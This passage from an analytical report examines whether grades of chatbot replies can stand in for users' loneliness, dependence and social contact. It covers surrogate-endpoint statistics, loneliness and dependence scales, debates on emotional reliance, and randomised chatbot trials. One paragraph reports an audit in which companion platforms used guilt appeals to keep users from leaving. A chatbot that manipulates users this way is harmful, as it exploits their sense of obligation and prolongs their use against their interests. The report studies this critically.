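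Because there were too few trials, the analysis behind these figures mostly treats each hospital or investigator as a small trial of its own. All the hospitals in a trial tested the same drugs, so a high R² among them is weaker evidence about a new drug than a high R² among trials of different drugs would be.

A related measure, the *surrogate threshold effect*, is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero benefit. In practice, this is the smallest effect for which the whole 95% prediction interval for Y lies on the side of benefit. It can be read from the trial-level graph and used as a decision rule. *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints*, a review by Ensor, Lee and colleagues (2013), lists it among the meta-analytic methods.

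An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that, across many past policies, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviation (SD) per unit rise in the share of passing replies, where one unit is a rise from no passing replies to all passing. Suppose also that predictions for a new policy are accurate to within 0.03 SD. A rise of 0.30 predicts a fall of 0.03 SD, give or take 0.03, so the threshold is 0.30. If predictions were accurate only to within 0.06 SD, the threshold would be 0.60, and OpenAI's rise of 0.47 in October 2025 would fall short of it. With a margin of 0.12 SD, the threshold would be 1.20, which no policy could reach, because a share cannot rise by more than 1. (Real prediction intervals widen towards the edge of the data, so the true calculation is somewhat harsher.)

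Any such prediction also assumes that the new policy affects users in much the same ways as the earlier ones did.

### The surrogate paradox

A chatbot policy could produce the surrogate paradox, in which S improves and Y gets worse even though better S normally goes with better Y. The numbers below are invented, except for OpenAI's 0.47.

Suppose a new policy raises the share of well-graded replies by 0.47, and loneliness falls by 0.10 SD per unit of that share. The better replies then reduce loneliness by 0.047 SD. But users also find the new chatbot more pleasant to talk to and spend 8 more minutes a day with it. If each extra daily minute adds 0.01 SD of loneliness, the extra time raises loneliness by 0.08 SD.

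| Path from policy to loneliness | Calculation | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Through better-graded replies | 0.47 × (−0.10) | −0.047 SD |
| Through extra time | 8 × 0.01 | +0.080 SD |
| Total | | +0.033 SD |

Users end up 0.033 SD lonelier, although every reply that the grader newly passes does them some good. The policy would have no net effect at 4.7 extra minutes. It would help users if extra minutes did no harm, or if the new replies led people to spend less time with the chatbot, but the grade would be the same in every case.

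The tests differ in what they would detect here:

- The individual-level association looks reassuring. Under either policy, users with better-graded replies are slightly less lonely.
- The capture condition fails, as it should. Among users with the same grade, those under the new policy are 0.08 SD lonelier.
- The proportion explained is 1 − 0.080/0.033, or about −1.4. The negative sign shows that the path through the grade runs against the total effect.
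- The trial-level result depends on the earlier policies. If they too added minutes whenever they raised grades, the graph would show loneliness rising with grades and would correctly predict harm. If they left the time alone, it would predict a benefit of 0.047 SD and would be wrong.

The association between grade and loneliness is weak in this example, which might suggest that a strong one would be safe. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, show that it would not. In the notation used here, their model is

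S = T + aX + noise
Y = −T + aX + noise

where T is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, higher values of Y are better, and X is a characteristic that people have before treatment. Treatment raises S by one unit and lowers Y by one unit for everybody. The correlation between S and Y is (a² − 1)/(a² + 5). With a = 10 it is already 0.94, and it approaches 1 as a grows. X could stand for having close friends, if users with friends both receive better-graded replies and feel better. The grade would then be an excellent guide to who is doing well and would point in exactly the wrong direction for choosing a policy.

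One remedy is to measure more things, since Prentice allows S to consist of several measurements. In the invented example, the grade and daily minutes together capture the whole effect. A surrogate index extends this idea by combining several short-term measures into a prediction of the outcome. This approach works only if the developer has thought of every important way the replies affect wellbeing. Users might, for example, sleep less or drop a friend without any change in daily minutes.

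Margueritte and colleagues describe a stricter requirement from earlier work, under which a surrogate is "consistent" only if the effect that passes through it has the same sign as the treatment's total effect. This rules out the paradox by definition. But checking whether a grade meets the requirement for a new policy requires knowing the sign of the policy's total effect on loneliness, which the grade was supposed to be used to predict.

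### The data that exist for chatbot replies

Each test requires outcomes for users, and OpenAI's system cards report none.

| Test | Data it requires | What OpenAI's cards contain |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-level association | Grades and later loneliness for the same users | Grades of replies |
| Capture condition and proportion explained | The same, from a randomised comparison of policies with a large effect on loneliness | A live test that counted undesirable replies |
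| Trial-level R² and surrogate threshold effect | Effects on grades and on loneliness from many policy changes | Grades for successive models |
| Check for the paradox | The total effect of the new policy on loneliness | Nothing |

Much of the grading uses test conversations, which have no real user whose loneliness could be measured. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, concludes that the capture condition cannot naturally be checked in such a setting. A developer could solve this by grading the replies that real users received and, with their consent, asking those users some weeks later how lonely they are. Outside researchers have run randomised trials that measured chatbot users' loneliness, and those who kept the transcripts could grade the replies by the developer's criteria.

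A cheaper study could skip the randomisation and look for an association between grades and loneliness among existing users. Freedman and colleagues saw some merit in this approach for chronic disease, where observational studies are more common than prevention trials and often find larger effects. But confounding is a strong objection. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* warns that baseline health can influence the choice of treatment, the surrogate and the outcome, and a chatbot user's circumstances could do the same. At most, such a study would establish the individual-level association, which can hold even when the paradox occurs.

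The required sample size is another difficulty, though a smaller one for developers than for academics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.033 SD at the 5% level, a trial would need about 14,400 users under each policy, or fewer if it gained precision by adjusting for users' loneliness at the start. That is very large for a psychology experiment, but the two groups together would equal only about 2% of the roughly 1.2 million people a week who, by The Decoder's calculation, show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

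There are too few policy changes to estimate the trial-level measures. OpenAI's July 2026 card lists five models' scores on the same long-conversation test, which gives four changes from one model to the next. Even if OpenAI knew how each change had affected loneliness, four data points would be too few. Molenberghs and colleagues considered five schizophrenia trials insufficient for their method, so they divided the trials by investigator. Each new model also differs from the last in many ways besides its replies to attached users, so a change in loneliness might have nothing to do with those replies.

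A developer could get more points by testing narrower changes, one at a time, on randomly chosen users. It could also divide a single launch by country or age group, as the medical analyses divided trials by hospital. Dividing a launch would be cheaper, but all the points would come from one policy change, so they would be poor evidence about what the next change will do.

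## Scales for loneliness, dependence and social withdrawal

To check whether better-graded replies help users, a developer has to measure how users are doing, usually with a questionnaire. Psychologists have studied loneliness scales since the 1970s. Scales for dependence on a chatbot are only a few years old, and researchers made some of them by rewording questions about other people to ask about chatbots.

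### Loneliness

Loneliness is the unwelcome feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, so people can be lonely with many contacts or content with few. The most common measure is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, named after the University of California, Los Angeles, and developed in 1978 mainly for young adults. The full form has 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "There are people I can talk to". People rate how often each statement applies to them, and researchers reverse the scores of the positive statements before adding up the total.

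The scale has several shorter forms. A widely used eight-item form keeps the four-point answers. The three-item form asks only how often someone lacks companionship, feels left out or feels isolated.

The main alternative is the De Jong Gierveld scale, which researchers in the Netherlands developed for older adults. It has 11 statements, such as "I miss having people around" and "There are enough people I feel close to". A short form has six statements.

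| Scale | Points per item | Range of totals | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 20 items | 1–4 | 20–80 | 0.89–0.94 |
| UCLA, 8 items | 1–4 | 8–32 | 0.84 (0.77 in a study of older adults) |
| UCLA, 3 items | 1–3 | 3–9 | 0.72–0.87 |
| De Jong Gierveld, 11 items | 0 or 1 | 0–11 | 0.84 |

Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to a scale's different items go together. Its maximum is 1. The UCLA figures come from *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale*, except for the study of older adults, which is *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness*. The De Jong Gierveld figure is an average from *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022), a review of eight scales.

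These numbers are respectable, but items can correlate without all measuring loneliness. Maes and colleagues judge that two of the 20 UCLA items don't measure it. One of them, "I am an outgoing person", is also in the eight-item form. A month of better chatbot replies is unlikely to make shy people outgoing, so that item will probably change little even if users' loneliness changes.

The short forms also lose information. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* cites a correlation of 0.82 between the three-item and 20-item forms, so they share about two thirds of their variation.

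Researchers disagree about how many things these scales measure. The UCLA scale was designed to measure one, but later factor analyses, which look for groups of items that vary together, have found anything from one to five. Sometimes the groups only separate positive statements from negative ones. The De Jong Gierveld scale has the same problem. Some researchers split it into "emotional" loneliness (the lack of a close attachment), measured by the six negative statements, and "social" loneliness (the lack of a wider circle), measured by the five positive ones. When Maes and colleagues classified the items by content, they nearly reversed these labels, putting all five positive statements under emotional loneliness and four of the six negative ones under social loneliness. These subscales are therefore not enough evidence to claim that a chatbot relieves one kind of loneliness but not the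 other.

### Can the scales detect change within weeks?

Without any intervention, UCLA scores are fairly stable. Maes and colleagues pooled five studies that gave people the scale twice, one to four weeks apart, and estimated a correlation of 0.83 between the two scores. They found no comparable studies of the De Jong Gierveld scale.

A scale with stable scores may still fail to register a real fall in loneliness. *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025), which the consultancy Alma Economics wrote for the UK government, identified 50 studies that had used loneliness scales to evaluate a programme or activity. Of these, 21 used the UCLA scale, 12 the De Jong Gierveld scale and 11 the three-item form. The report found no basis in the literature for ranking the scales by how well they detect change. Experts whom Alma Economics interviewed thought that longer scales detect it better.

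Coarse answer options add to the difficulty. Someone who goes from "often" to "sometimes" lonely may feel that life has changed a great deal, but their answer moves by only one step. The De Jong Gierveld scoring is even coarser because it counts "more or less" as lonely on every item. A person who used to answer "yes" to "I often feel rejected" and now answers "more or less" gets the same score.

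It also matters whether people understand the items the same way each time. Maes and colleagues report that in one Canadian sample, the relationship between the UCLA items and underlying loneliness could not be shown to be the same after two weeks. The De Jong Gierveld scale passed a stricter version of this test over the same interval, also in Canadian adults. A control group removes much of this problem, because a general drift in how people read the questions would affect both groups.

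An unchanged loneliness score can therefore be hard to interpret. The UK report describes a large study in England of link workers, who connect people with local activities and services. Wellbeing improved but loneliness scores didn't, and the experts couldn't tell whether the programme hadn't reduced loneliness or the questions hadn't detected the reduction. A chatbot trial that found no change in loneliness scores would leave the same uncertainty.

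### What 0.10 SD means in points

Trials usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), which are hard to picture. An effect of 0.10 SD is realistic for this field. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks were about that much less lonely.

*Opposing Association of Situational and Chronic Loneliness with Interpersonal Distance* reports a mean of 42.84 and an SD of 13.23 on the 20-item UCLA form, so an effect of 0.10 SD is 1.3 points on a scale with a 60-point range. For the eight-item form, the best source is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The SD at the start was 0.77 per item, or about 6.2 for the total,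 so an effect of 0.10 SD is 0.6 points. The average score would fall by that much if about three in five users lowered one of their eight answers by one step and nobody else changed.

Whether that matters to anyone is a question for a *minimal important difference*, the smallest change that people notice and care about. The UCLA scale seems to have no established one. What researchers do have is a threshold for *reliable change*, which is the change in one person's score that random error would rarely produce:

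reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

*Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, an analysis of an online therapy trial, puts the threshold for reliable change at 2.73 to 2.92 points on a nine-item UCLA form with totals from 9 to 36. With its reliability of 0.90, the formula gives a threshold of 0.88 SD, almost nine times the effect in question. Using the retest correlation of 0.83 raises the threshold to about 15 points on the 20-item form, because that correlation also reflects ordinary fluctuations in how lonely people feel.

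An average effect of 1.3 points can still be real, since a large trial can establish an average change far too small to detect in any one person. But readers can learn little from the average about who changed. Everyone might have improved by about a point, or one user in ten might have improved by 13 points while the rest didn't change. The second result would be very encouraging for a policy meant for a small group of attached users. Trials should report the spread of changes so that readers can distinguish these cases.

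### Contact with other people

A loneliness scale can't measure social withdrawal, because people can lose contact with others without feeling lonelier. Fang and colleagues therefore also used the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, or Lubben-6, which gerontologists developed to identify isolated older people. Respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, can confide in and could call on for help, then answer the same questions about friends. The family and friends questions form separate subscales, and each answer scores 0 to 5.

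The Lubben-6 is a sensible way to identify people with very few social contacts, but it is not sensitive to withdrawal over a few weeks. A user who went from seeing four friends every week to seeing each of them once a month would keep the same score. The score would change only once the user saw some friends less than once a month or no longer felt able to confide in them. If chatbots displace human contact by making it shorter or less frequent, a four-week trial using this scale could easily miss the effect.

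*Experience sampling*, in which researchers send people short, frequent surveys about the recent past, is better suited to the purpose. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 625 ChatGPT users reported on most days how many social interactions they had and how long they spent socialising. People remember one day better than a month, and a series of daily reports shows whether a difference between groups is growing. With chatbot logs for the same days, researchers could also examine whether people have less human contact on days when they use the chatbot heavily. However, people skip surveys, and a daily question about socialising may itself nudge them to socialise.

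### Dependence on a chatbot

Some researchers study dependence by comparing it to human relationships, asking whether users miss the chatbot as they might miss a person. Others draw on addiction research and ask whether use has become compulsive or harmful. A user who is fond of a chatbot but has no trouble putting it away at bedtime could score high on the first kind of measure and low on the second.

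Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with the "craving" subscale of the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale, which concerns dependence on other people and which they adapted to refer to a chatbot. The subscale covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. They measured compulsive use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which covers excessive use and the damage it does in other areas of life. Yu, Chen and Yang, who developed that scale, called their 2024 validation "a preliminary report" in its title.

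Fang and colleagues call their scales validated, but evidence about dependence on a partner doesn't automatically apply to dependence on a chatbot. Feeling unable to cope without ChatGPT may be quite a different problem from feeling unable to cope without one's husband. The trial also relied on participants' own reports to measure impairment. No clinician interviewed them, and nobody checked their answers against other evidence, such as missed work.

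A more practical problem is that hardly anyone in the trial was dependent. After a week of use, the average score was 1.45 on the emotional dependence scale and 1.20 on the problematic use scale, where 1 is the lowest possible score. A policy that prevents dependence can't lower a score that is already at the minimum. OpenAI flags about 0.15% of ChatGPT users a week for emotional reliance. If the trial's participants resembled ordinary users, only one or two of the 981 would have been in that group. A trial meant to validate the emotional-reliance grade would have to recruit such users deliberately, and it would need a control group because their high scores would tend to fall anyway.

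Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week because the questions make little sense to someone who hasn't yet used the assigned chatbot. But by then the chatbot may already have had some effect. Their main analysis adjusts the final scores for the week-one scores, which could remove part of the effect the trial was meant to measure.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of *relationship-seeking AI*, meaning a chatbot that shows personality, simulated emotion and personal investment to build a bond. The trial borrowed the distinction between liking an experience and wanting more of it from addiction research, since people can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. It also took four signs of attachment from research on relationships and measured them each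 week in 2,028 British adults. The main one was separation distress, or how sad users felt when conversations ended. The others were feeling understood, disclosing personal information, and reliance.

These questions don't necessarily measure dependence. Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the result depends on when researchers ask. The reliance measure includes acting on the chatbot's advice or using its information, which anyone who followed a good recipe from it would report. And being sad when a conversation ends doesn't necessarily harm the rest of a person's life.

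Psychologists have also begun to write scales for chatbots from scratch. Banks developed the 12-item Machine Companionship Scale with 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three quarters of whom named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as their companion. She then checked its structure in another 249 people. Its two factors are whether the exchange feels purposeful and enriching (seven items) and whether the user feels in tune with the AI (five items). Both are highly consistent, at 0.93 and 0.92. Because the scale measures companionship as a good experience, a high score isn't evidence of dependence. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) used the scale to help sort the 467 users into five profiles, which differed strongly in how cared for and close users felt but only weakly in loneliness.

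### Logs and goodbyes

Developers already have logs of chatbot use, which can help check what people report about themselves, but the logs need interpretation. Fang and colleagues asked participants to chat for at least five minutes a day, yet the text group averaged 4.35 minutes, as estimated from the messages exchanged. Either many participants cut their sessions short or the estimate is too low. Logs also omit use of rival products and don't distinguish 40 minutes of tax questions from 40 minutes of consolation.

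Self-reported AI use can differ from logged use. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, some people gave up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the trial ended, they reported spending less time on AI than the control group, by 0.43 SD, but the ChatGPT logs showed no significant difference. Only 326 of the 442 people in the follow-up shared their logs, and the estimates from them are imprecise, so the self-reports may have been right. But the self-reports could also reflect how people thought two weeks without AI should have changed their habits.

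Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test of attachment, in which participants chose whether to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot. This has an advantage over a questionnaire because saying goodbye takes more effort than ticking a box. But it yields only one yes-or-no choice per person, and people may say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. To measure dependence, the choice would have to predict something more serious, such as failed attempts to use the chatbot less.

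### How the answers can distort a link with grades

Several features of these scales could produce an association between reply grades and loneliness, dependence or social withdrawal when users' lives haven't changed, or hide one when they have.

*Research on the measurement of loneliness* cites experts who say that participants in loneliness programmes sometimes give answers that reflect well on the programme. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit the effects of expectations by having the control group give up AI too, for one day. In a test of response policies, it helps that the developer needn't tell users which policy they have, but the replies may still reveal it. If a chatbot earns high grades by praising human company, users also learn which answers sound healthy, and some will report more contact with friends than they have had. Others could notice for the first time how seldom they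 see anyone and report more loneliness. The first reaction would make highly graded replies look better for wellbeing than they are, and the second would make a helpful policy look harmful.

Users who are attached to a chatbot may also count it as a companion when they answer. The item "I lack companionship" doesn't specify human companionship, so a warmer chatbot could improve answers to it without changing answers to "There are people I can talk to", which refers to people. Since loneliness is a feeling, that improvement may be real, but it wouldn't show that users had more human company.

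When a dependence scale includes items about heavy use, its score can change even if dependence doesn't. For example, three items on a ten-item scale might ask about time spent with the chatbot. If a new policy shortened conversations, users might answer those three items half a point lower on average while craving the chatbot as much as ever. The average score would fall by 0.15 points, or 0.43 SD using the SD of 0.35 that Fang and colleagues found for problematic use, which would look like a large reduction in dependence. The overlap can also hide a real effect of the chatbot's replies on dependence, because people who use it all day for work will score high on the time items however it responds to users who are attached to it. Reporting the time items separately from those on distress and loss of control would expose both problems.

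Using a language model to look for signs of dependence in the transcripts would be a poor substitute for the questionnaires in a validation study, because the grade and the outcome would then come from the same text and could share the same errors. Fang and colleagues used such classifiers to explore the conversations in their study, but alongside questionnaires.

Plain random error mostly hides associations. The observed correlation between two measures is roughly

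true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Measurement error would shrink a true correlation of −0.30 between grades and loneliness to about −0.19 if the loneliness scale had a reliability of 0.83 and a grade based on a few replies per user had a reliability of 0.50. Error in the loneliness scale also increases the number of users needed to detect a difference of 0.033 SD in a trial, from 14,400 per policy with a perfect scale to about 17,400 with a reliability of 0.83. Grading more replies per user would strengthen the observed correlation but would not reduce the number of users the trial needs.

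## Whether emotional reliance on a chatbot is a harm

A dependence scale can measure whether someone relies on a chatbot more than before, but not whether this is bad for them. Researchers and critics take at least four views. Some think emotional reliance is harmful in itself. Others see it as a sign of existing loneliness, as a useful way of coping, or as harmful only when it displaces contact with people or impairs daily life. These views imply different true endpoints, so a developer has to choose among them before it can validate a grade.

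### Four views of reliance

Those who consider reliance harmful in itself argue that a friend's sympathy is worth having partly because the friend cares, whereas a chatbot produces sympathetic words without caring. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, reports that US researchers call this "pretend empathy". One of them, the MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle, worries that it affects how children learn to tell people from objects. COMETS (2024), the ethics committee of the French research agency CNRS, accepts that bonds with social robots can bring benefits but warns that users may develop the illusion of a close, trusting relationship. On this view, users can be content and still be missing something, like a contented man whose wife only pretends to love him.

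Most adults know that they are talking to software. Sahandi and Banks found that users could feel deep companionship without believing that the chatbot had a mind. Their paper treats these bonds as real experiences rather than mistakes. A critic can reply that simulated care affects people's feelings even when they know it is simulated, and that a company profits from it. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* takes this criticism seriously but notes that it does not show that every attachment is pathological. For adults, the remaining question is what makes a life good, which loneliness scores cannot settle. Turkle's worry about children is harder to dismiss, because some children believe there is a person inside the phone.

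Reliance may instead be a sign of existing loneliness. People who have few friends or fear rejection have more reason to confide in software, so reliance and loneliness would be correlated even if the chatbot affected neither. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) also assumes that loneliness comes first. It uses a survey of 277 AI companion users to study how different people form intimate bonds with AI in response to loneliness.

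A sign of a problem can also become a cause of it, as when someone drinks because of stress and the drinking causes more stress. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* lists a survey of 496 users in China in which dependency accounted for part of the link between emotional involvement with a chatbot and poorer communication with people. A single survey can't show whether the dependency or the poorer communication came first. People who find conversation difficult may turn to a chatbot for that reason, and only studies that follow users over time can begin to separate the two explanations.

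If lonely people turn to chatbots because it helps, reliance may be doing them good. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, summarises experiments, some of them his own, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The companion helped mainly because users felt heard. In another study he cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* also treats reliance as a way for people to compensate for something they lack, and cautions against reading a high dependence score as addiction or harm.

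The relief seems to be short-lived. It persisted through a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. In another study, daily texts with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than daily texts with a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand. A chatbot might also ease the discomfort that would otherwise push someone to ring a friend. One reply is that temporary relief is still worth having, and that some people can't find anyone to text. That argument is convincing for a housebound widower, but much less so for a student in a hall of residence.

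Emotional reliance on a chatbot can be a sign of social difficulties and also a comfort to the same people. *Human 2.0?* describes a survey of people who had used AI friendship apps. Their overreliance rose with loneliness and fear of social judgement, but also with the wellbeing they felt they got from the relationship.

The remaining view judges reliance by its consequences. *A critical narrative synthesis* uses the word "dependence" only where people have impaired control or suffer functional harm. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* likewise considers dependence dangerous when it detracts from a user's other relationships and interests. On this view, the same habit can affect people differently, since an hour with a chatbot each evening may replace television or a conversation with one's husband. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling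 older adults* similarly argues that people who use chatbots the same amount may do so for casual enjoyment, for some extra reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

This standard detects harm late, and it can miss people who have no relationships for the chatbot to displace. If a friendless user would have joined a choir but spends the evenings with a chatbot instead, they have lost something even though no existing relationship has suffered. A randomised trial can detect such losses, because some people in the comparison group will take up activities like the choir. Loss of control may also be an earlier warning sign than a failed friendship. Of the four views, this one is the most useful to a developer, because evidence can show whether a policy has reduced users' contact with other people or impaired their lives.

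### Attachment and addiction

Two works from 2026 define attachment in nearly the same way but reach different conclusions. One is a critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. According to Dolan, the team examined 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints. It separated physical robots from software and interpreted the studies without pooling their results. The team concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

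In the review, attachment means more than fondness or frequent use. In classic attachment theory, the person someone is attached to serves four functions. De Freitas argues that AI companions serve all four, and the right-hand column gives some of his evidence.

| Function | Evidence from AI companions |
|---|---|
| Proximity: the person wants to stay close | In interviews, 14 Replika users described daily sessions of minutes to hours, and some kept the app open at work |
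| Separation distress: absence or loss hurts | Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet |
| Safe haven: the person turns to it when upset | Conversations relieved loneliness, and users felt heard |
| Secure base: it gives the confidence to explore | Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university |

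The evidence in the table comes from different groups of people and, in some cases, different products. It is good evidence that each function occurs in some users, but not that one chatbot serves all four functions for the same person, which the strict definition requires. The secure-base row has the weakest evidence, as De Freitas acknowledges. Students felt closer to their university, but this doesn't show that the chatbot gave them the security to go out and explore.

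The review's negative conclusion also has limits. Its 12 studies are not exhaustive, and nobody can fully retrace how they were selected because the original search logs did not survive. The review's criticism that researchers blur concepts seems fair. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review, found one definition of AI addiction that combines excessive attachment with difficulty stopping. But if studies never properly measured the four functions, we can infer little about how many users are attached from the fact that those studies did not demonstrate attachment.

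The criteria for addiction are loss of control, use that crowds out other priorities, and continued use despite conflict and real-world harm. Much of the evidence offered for chatbot addiction doesn't address these criteria. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal, "even if not clinically diagnosable". But grief isn't enough to show addiction, since people also grieve for pets. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose a framework of behavioural addiction, which could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their paper is a viewpoint article based on emerging clinical observations, so it can motivate research on vulnerable users but can't establish how common the problem is.

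Most of this literature is about companion apps, and ChatGPT may be different. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Findings about Replika may therefore overstate how attached the average ChatGPT user is, but they may apply to the small minority of users OpenAI flags.

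Neither label establishes whether a user is being harmed. De Freitas thinks that attachment can be beneficial and criticizes particular design choices. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used manipulative tactics, such as guilt appeals, when users tried to leave, and these tactics kept people in the conversation longer. De Freitas suggests that such messages engage the user's urge to look after others, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone who seems in need. He also predicts that this feeling of responsibility, more than the comfort of the chatbot, explains why some users withdraw from people. That prediction is untested, but graders can mark down replies in which the chatbot begs the user to stay before it is tested.

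### Liking and wanting

Addiction research offers a way to distinguish comfort from compulsion without treating all heavy use as suspect. *Liking* is the pleasure people get from something while they have it, and *wanting* is the pull towards having it again. The two normally rise and fall together, so someone who stops enjoying a television series stops watching it. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's theory of drug addiction holds that liking and wanting depend on partly separate brain processes. Repeated use can intensify the wanting while the pleasure stays the same or fades, which is how a smoker can crave cigarettes they barely enjoy.

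Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less is a proposed sign of dependence. If relying on a chatbot helped users cope, they would return for the comfort. If the comfort fades while the urge to return grows, something else must be bringing them back, such as a cue or a habit. The guilt appeals that De Freitas describes could produce the same pattern without craving, by making users feel obliged to return.

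The combination of rising wanting and falling liking is suggestive but not conclusive. Liking tends to fall as a product's novelty wears off, and people often want things they don't enjoy, such as a dental appointment. A trial's averages can also mislead. Suppose half the users get bored, so their liking drops one point and their wanting stays the same, while the other half grow keener, so their wanting rises one point and their liking stays the same. Average liking then falls and average wanting rises, each by half a point, although no user shows both changes. A trial should therefore report how many individual users showed both.

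Dependence doesn't have to involve a loss of pleasure, either. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether anyone's enjoyment was fading. But it suggests that a test based on liking and wanting would miss dependent users who still enjoy their chatbot.

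### What a grade should be standing in for

The four views lead to different judgements of the same policy. Suppose that a new policy makes attached users rely on the chatbot less.

| View of reliance | True endpoint | Is the fall in reliance good news? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in itself | Reliance | Yes, by definition |
| Marker of loneliness | Loneliness | Only if loneliness fell too |
| Useful coping | Loneliness and general wellbeing | Probably not, unless users found better support |
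| Harmful through displacement or impairment | Contact with people and daily functioning | Only if these improved |

If emotional reliance is only a marker of loneliness, discouraging it leaves users writing fewer affectionate messages but just as lonely as before. If reliance also comforts them, discouraging it makes them worse off. As a marker, reliance can still help a developer identify people who may need support. Graders should then reward replies that respond well to the user's loneliness, whether or not the user keeps confiding in the chatbot.

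If reliance lies on the path to harm, reducing it could do real good. But reliance is then itself a surrogate for loneliness or withdrawal, and the grade is a surrogate for a surrogate:

grade → reliance → contact with people → loneliness

Evidence would have to support each link, and two fairly good links do not guarantee a good chain. Let r₁ be the trial-level correlation between a policy's effect on grades and its effect on reliance, and r₂ the correlation between its effect on reliance and its effect on loneliness, with all three measures scored so that higher is better. The correlation between effects on grades and effects on loneliness can then be as low as

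r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

When both links have the same R², this simplifies to 2R² − 1. The five schizophrenia trials that Molenberghs and colleagues analysed had a trial-level R² of 0.56. Two links of that strength would guarantee a correlation of only 0.12 between the grade and loneliness, and two links with an R² of 0.5 would not guarantee a positive correlation at all. The true correlation could be far higher, and would be 0.56 if the grade were related to loneliness only through reliance. To find out, a developer would have to measure loneliness, and might as well then validate the grade against it directly.

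OpenAI's written definition is closest to the view that reliance harms people through its consequences, since it covers exclusive attachment that undermines relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That criterion is sensible, but those consequences occur in the user's life, and the grader has only the conversation. In OpenAI's example exchange, the user states only a preference for talking to AIs and mentions no neglected friends or missed work, so the message could have come from a recluse or from a sociable person who had just left a bad party.

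A sociable user will probably ignore the sample reply's praise of human company, but a reclusive one may feel rebuffed by it. The reply's closing question, about what makes these conversations easier, may be its most useful part, because the answer could show whether the user is lonely, comforted or withdrawing from people.

The developer should therefore choose a validation study's true endpoints in advance. Contact with people and impairment in daily life are good primary choices, with loneliness measured alongside them and reliance reported as an intermediate step. These outcomes may conflict, as in the study described in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026). If a policy made attached users feel better but see fewer people, those who value coping and those who worry about displacement would disagree about whether it had succeeded.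 The developer should also say beforehand how much lost contact it would accept in exchange for comfort, because once the results are in it will be tempted to favour whichever outcome improved.

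## Trials that varied how the chatbot talks

Since 2025, several research teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots that talk in different ways and followed them for days or weeks. These trials vary the replies, or the rules behind them, and measure how users feel, how attached they become and sometimes how lonely they are. OpenAI's published scores assess only the replies. Three of the trials are large and long enough to describe in detail.

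Fang and colleagues split 981 participants into nine groups by medium and type of conversation in the four-week trial that MIT ran with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT by text, through a neutral voice, or through an engaging voice instructed to be more expressive and emotionally responsive. Some received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

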